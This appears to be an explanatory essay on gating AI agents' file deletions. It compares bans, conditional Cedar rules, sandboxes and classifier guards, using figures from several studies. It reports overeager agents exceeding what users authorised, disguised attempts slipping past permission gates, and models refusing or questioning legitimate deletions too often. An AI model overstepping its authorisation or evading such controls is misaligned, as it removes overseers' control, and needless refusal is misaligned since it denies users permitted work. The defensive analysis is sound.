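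Adding more patterns would not turn such a list into a conditional rule, because a pattern can recognise a command or a file path but can't check whether a file contains a secret or whether an owner has approved a deletion. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares security rules from people's Claude Code instruction files with the product's built-in controls. A classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, and human labels suggest the true share is well below that. For rules about authorisation or approval, which are closest to the ticket condition, the classifier's estimate was 6.9%.

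### Comparing the options

| | List that matches command text | Ban in the storage service | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| False denials | Legitimate deletions that match a pattern | All legitimate deletions | Legitimate deletions that lack evidence |
| Wrong permits | Harmful deletions that match no pattern | None | Harmful deletions with misleading evidence |
| Bypass | Any route that avoids the command check | Only through an exempt account | Depends on where the company enforces the rule |
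| Upkeep | Grows as new commands appear | Little | Issuers, limits, lists and tests |
| Ease of review | Easy to read, but gaps are hard to see | Easy | Harder, because reviewers must know where each fact comes from |

The bucket's rule covers the same deletion routes as a storage ban because the storage service denies deletion to everyone except the enforcement point. However, unlike a ban with no exempt accounts, the rule requires the enforcement point to have an account that can delete files, and anyone who stole that account's key could also delete them.

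The text-matching list needs the most upkeep if the company wants it to be complete. Chen and Lin estimate that completing a list aimed at specific operations would take 217 more commands on average. A conditional rule needs fewer changes, but each one requires more thought. The structural checks by Yu and colleagues, which caught faults in more than a third of the draft airline rules, can automate part of the review. They take only milliseconds, so they can run each time the engine loads its rules. They compare the names in a rule with the tools' published descriptions, not with the written policy, so a person still has to check that the rule matches what the company intended.

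### What fixed rules refuse

In *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), an agent attempted 20 tasks under different policies, with five trials of each. It completed 12.2 tasks on average under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under a fixed policy that banned every change, because every task required writing something. With a policy generated for each task's context, it completed about 60%, or 12 tasks. The ban on deletion therefore did not reduce the number of completed tasks compared with the contextual policy, but it failed to stop other actions that were inappropriate in context.

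These results are preliminary, and they depend on what the tasks required. A ban on deletion appears to block little work if few tasks involve deleting anything. For the cleanup agent, it would be more like the ban on every change, because nearly all of that agent's work is deletion.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) reports a similar drawback for agents that write software. Using one fixed set of permissions for every task stopped all the attacks but reduced the share of completed tasks from 72.94% to 8.24%, mainly by blocking writes to the code repository. The paper adds that a fixed policy may be enough for tasks that follow a known, fixed pattern.

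*Sapien* (2026) explains that a fixed allow-list is hard to tighten because it can't refer to facts that change while the agent works. If it permits everything the task might need, it also permits actions the task doesn't need. A rule that bans deletion avoids this problem, but it also blocks necessary deletions.

Conditional rules also produce false denials. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, rule-based checks raised false alarms in 22 runs. In 15, the user had authorised the recipient only in free text, which the check did not read, and in the other seven the policy was ambiguous. A conditional rule on the bucket would similarly deny a legitimate deletion if an owner approved it in a chat message and never opened a ticket. The company can ask the owner to enter the approval in the ticket system, but a blanket ban would block the deletion even with that approval.

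### A policy gate combined with a sandbox

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured both kinds of error in one system. A planner proposes an action, a gate with fixed rules decides on it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the records. Of the 313 test cases, 54 were harmless tasks. The rest covered openly dangerous operations, disguised ones, tampering with approvals, and deliberate faults in the system.

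The table shows the results for 117 disguised attempts that could actually have run, and for the harmless tasks.

| Controls | Harmful attempts that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that matches text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full gate and executor checks | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox restricts what a program can change, regardless of which command started it. The last two rows differ only in the sandbox, so the sandbox accounts for the drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. This supports placing a control where the operation happens, such as a ban in the storage service.

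The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran attempts against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could test it (7.6%) took effect. The similar rates overstate the model's accuracy, because none of the five attempts it predicted would succeed did. The real sandbox also restricted deletions less consistently than other changes, and one attempt deleted a decoy file outside the permitted area without an error message. A company should therefore test deletions separately, even if its sandbox reliably blocks writes.

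At first, the system seemed to refuse 11 of the 54 harmless tasks (20.4%). A review of each case showed that five only read data, which the model of the sandbox had wrongly treated as writing. That left six false denials, or 11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 22%. The gate's rules had refused none of these six, so making them more lenient would not have helped. They allowed work in the workspace and in a temporary area, but the sandbox allowed changes only in the session's working folder.

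The gate's count of zero refusals on harmless tasks also depends on Jing's method. When the gate asked for human approval, Jing treated the action as carried out. Harmless tasks that would have had to wait for approval were therefore not counted as refusals, and harmful tasks that a person might have stopped were counted as having succeeded.

Excessive refusals can also hide a fault. A programming error caused two parts of the gate to reject every request they received, so the system looked stricter in the totals. Running the benchmark exposed the error, which nobody had found by reviewing the design.

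Jing also tested whether a prompt telling models to seek explicit approval before any dangerous action could replace the gate. Three models each judged 150 cases five times. GPT-6 Astra was too permissive, treating a bare "please execute this" as approval and never refusing outright. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were too cautious, asking for confirmation in 28.0% and 62.7% of their calls on harmless cases, respectively, and questioning legitimate deletions inside the workspace. The models gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases.

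### Guards that use a model's judgement

A separate model can judge the agent's actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier that does this in auto mode. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first flagged. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

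| | False positives on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The 52 examples came from real sessions at Anthropic. The second stage removes most of the unnecessary refusals but lets more harmful actions through. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

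In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but allowed the action based on approval that did not cover it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) but had not agreed to the destructive step the agent chose. The `ticket_valid` rule avoids this mistake by comparing the approved file, version and operation with the request. The classifier can handle actions that have no such rule, and a false positive usually leads to only one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach.

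*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a guard made of fixed checks with one that uses a language model, both tested on customer service agents in a simulated shop. The fixed guard, Tool-Guard, reads the proposed tool call, the database and earlier tool results. Policy-Guard gives a language model the shop's policy, the whole conversation and a checklist for the tool.

| | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
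|---|---|---|
| Writes blocked in ordinary conversations | 0.0–5.9% | 18.4–38.3% |
| Ordinary conversations with an authorised write that never went through | 0% | 8.1% |
| Ordinary tasks completed (92.7% with no guard) | 95.6% | 85.9% |
| Attack conversations with a forbidden or unauthorised action (17.3% with no guard) | 8.4% | 6.6% |

The ranges in the first row cover six agent models. Some blocks were correct, because agents sometimes attempt an unauthorised action during an ordinary task. All of Tool-Guard's blocks in ordinary conversations stopped unauthorised calls. Policy-Guard blocked 322 authorised calls, of which 175 went through later, after the agent completed a step such as getting explicit confirmation, and 147 never went through.

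Policy-Guard stopped slightly more harmful actions but interfered with much more legitimate work. Tool-Guard's checks resemble a conditional deletion rule, so its low rate of wrong refusals is encouraging. But the researchers wrote the checks for this one shop, and fixed checks can miss a violation that shows only in the conversation.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Control | Legitimate work refused | Harm that got through | Source of the harmful cases |
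|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and sandbox | 6 of 54 tasks | 9 of 117 attempts | Attempts written to get around the rules |
| Claude Code's classifier | 0.4% of 10,000 calls | 17% of 52 actions | Real sessions in which an agent overreached |
| Tool-Guard | 0 of 1,242 conversations | 8.4% of conversations | Simulated customers who deceived the agent |
| Policy-Guard | 101 of 1,242 conversations | 6.6% of conversations | The same customers |

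The classifier's 0.4% and the 11.1% for the gate and sandbox aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of calls and the second a share of tasks. If a task took 30 calls, each with an independent 0.4% chance of a wrong refusal, the chance of at least one wrong refusal would be 1 − 0.996³⁰, or about 11%. The harmful cases differ even more, because the 313-case test contains disguised attempts, while an agent that misreads a vague instruction isn't trying to avoid detection.

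*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) also objects that evaluations of permission gates score a yes-or-no classifier without testing whether the agent can work out what it is allowed to do, and that companies' tests of their own products cover only one agent on a closed set of cases. The paper warns against stating the permitted scope in the test prompt, because the agent can then match the text instead of inferring the limits.

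None of these studies reports refusals to remove hazards separately. They count a refusal to delete malware the same as a refusal to do something unimportant, even though the malware can keep causing harm. An average over all actions can also hide a high refusal rate for deletions. If only 100 of the 10,000 calls to Claude Code had been deletions, all of the classifier's roughly 40 false positives could have been among them. The company therefore needs to measure refusals among its own deletions.

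### When a ban costs less

The earlier illustration had 1,000 requests, of which 900 were legitimate. A perfectly enforced ban refuses all 1,000, so it makes 900 false denials and no wrong permits. The mixed rule, with illustrative error rates of 2.9% on legitimate requests and 6.1% on the rest, makes about 26 false denials and 6 wrong permits.

```
False denials the mixed rule avoids    900 - 26.1   = 873.9
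Wrong permits the ban avoids           100 x 0.0614 = 6.14

Break-even, leak-proof ban             873.9 / 6.14       = 142
Break-even, ban that misses 3%         873.9 / (6.14 - 3) = 278
```

A ban that blocks every harmful request is better than the conditional rule only if one wrong deletion does more harm than about 142 false denials. If the ban misses 3% of harmful requests while still refusing every legitimate one, that threshold rises to about 278. If it misses more than 6.14%, it causes more wrong deletions and more false denials than the conditional rule, so it is worse however the two errors are weighted.

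If each false denial takes an engineer ten minutes to resolve, the first break-even point is about 24 hours of work. Restoring an installer from a tested backup takes much less, so the mixed rule would be better in that case. Losing customer records that nobody can recreate could do far more harm than losing 24 hours of work, so the ban would be better there. For version 7, the harm from a false denial includes infected downloads before somebody acts. Allowing quarantine under the ban would prevent most of them.

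The break-even point also depends on how often the agent's requests are legitimate:

| Legitimate requests | Number of false denials that one wrong deletion must outweigh |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 |
| 90% | 142 |
| 99% | 1,566 |

The quality of the evidence can matter more than either of these factors. In the earlier scanner example, where most of the flagged files were harmless, a rule that relied on a single pattern match and a backup would permit about 18 correct deletions and 60 wrong ones. The ban would be better even if a wrong deletion did only a third as much harm as a false denial. Requiring a second, independent detector would reduce the wrong deletions to about 0.06 on average, and the ban would then be better only if a wrong deletion did more than about 290 times as much harm as a false denial. The company should therefore improve a weak hazard check before replacing a ban with a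 conditional rule.

Measured rates can also leave a wide range of possible break-even points. In the replay example, the break-even point is about 100 based on the estimated wrong permits, but it could be anywhere from about 30 to 440. If the company believes a wrong deletion is as bad as 200 false denials, it needs more labels before it can choose.

The ban's count of zero wrong deletions assumes that nobody carries out the refused deletions by hand. If an engineer handles them all and wrongly deletes 5 of the 100 files that should stay, the ban prevents only about one more wrong deletion than the mixed rule. The ban still delays all 900 legitimate deletions, so a wrong deletion would have to do more harm than about 770 of these delays for the ban to be the better choice.

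### When a ban is the right choice

A blanket ban is right for irreplaceable data. Suppose a company stores crash reports from customers' computers, keeps no backups and could not collect the reports again. One wrong deletion could make an old fault impossible to investigate, while wrongly blocking a deletion would only take up some storage space. If the company later started backing up the reports and testing the copies, it could reconsider the ban.

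A ban is usually also right if there is no trustworthy issuer of evidence. If the audit shows that the agent can produce all the evidence itself, the rule may permit every request, including all 100 illegitimate ones. The break-even point then falls to 900 / 100, so the ban is better if a wrong deletion does more harm than nine false denials. The same applies if the agent is also the scanner and the company has no second detector.

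Banning deletion has almost no downside for an agent that never needs to delete anything, such as one that only writes release notes. A conditional rule would need upkeep and could wrongly permit a deletion, without preventing any false denials.

### Combining a few bans with conditional permissions

A company doesn't have to choose one approach for all its data. It can ban a few deletions absolutely and permit others under conditions:

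| What the agent asks to delete | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One version of an installer | Conditional permission | The scanner and the owners can supply independent evidence |
| A crash report | Ban | Nobody can replace it |
| A backup or its encryption key | Ban | Other deletions depend on the backup |
| The whole bucket | Ban | One mistake would remove every installer |
| A decision log or a policy file | Ban | Reviewers need the log, and the policy protects everything else |

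The last three bans also protect the conditional rule. If the agent could delete backups, a deletion that was recoverable when the rule permitted it could later become permanent.

In Cedar, the bans need one short policy, once the company has added the actions to the schema:

```cedar
forbid (
    principal is Agent,
    action in [
        Action::"deleteCrashReport",
        Action::"deleteBackup",
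        Action::"destroyKey",
        Action::"deleteBucket",
        Action::"deleteLog",
        Action::"deletePolicy"
    ],
    resource
);
```

Default deny already covers these actions, but the explicit prohibition still holds if someone later writes a `permit` that is too broad. The prohibition has no conditions, so it applies even when a fact is missing. It is also easy to review, because anyone can read the six names and check whether any are missing.

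The storage and backup services should enforce the same bans, so that the bans apply even if an agent never contacts the policy engine. They must be narrow enough that they don't block deletions the conditional rule allows.

Claude Code's classifier lets exceptions override block rules. According to Anthropic, it checks each action against more than twenty default block rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. Overrides are useful for routine coding, where a broad rule sometimes blocks something harmless, but a company's absolute bans on deletion by agents should have no exceptions. If engineers need to delete an old backup, they can do it themselves with an account that no agent can use.

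A text-matching list can still be useful in the agent's own software. In Jing's test, the gate that matched text cut successful attempts by more than half. Such a list can also stop an accidental deletion before the request leaves the agent's computer, and can direct the agent to the deletion tool instead. But the company should set up the other controls as though the list did not exist.

Combining layers can create the kind of mismatch that caused the false denials in Jing's study. Suppose the company adds a folder for test installers to the conditional rule but forgets to give the enforcement point's account permission to delete there. The engine will permit deletions that the storage service then refuses. The decision log records these as permits, so a count of denials would not include them. The company can find possible mismatches with the same comparison that reveals bypasses, by checking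 the log for permits without a matching completed deletion in the storage service.
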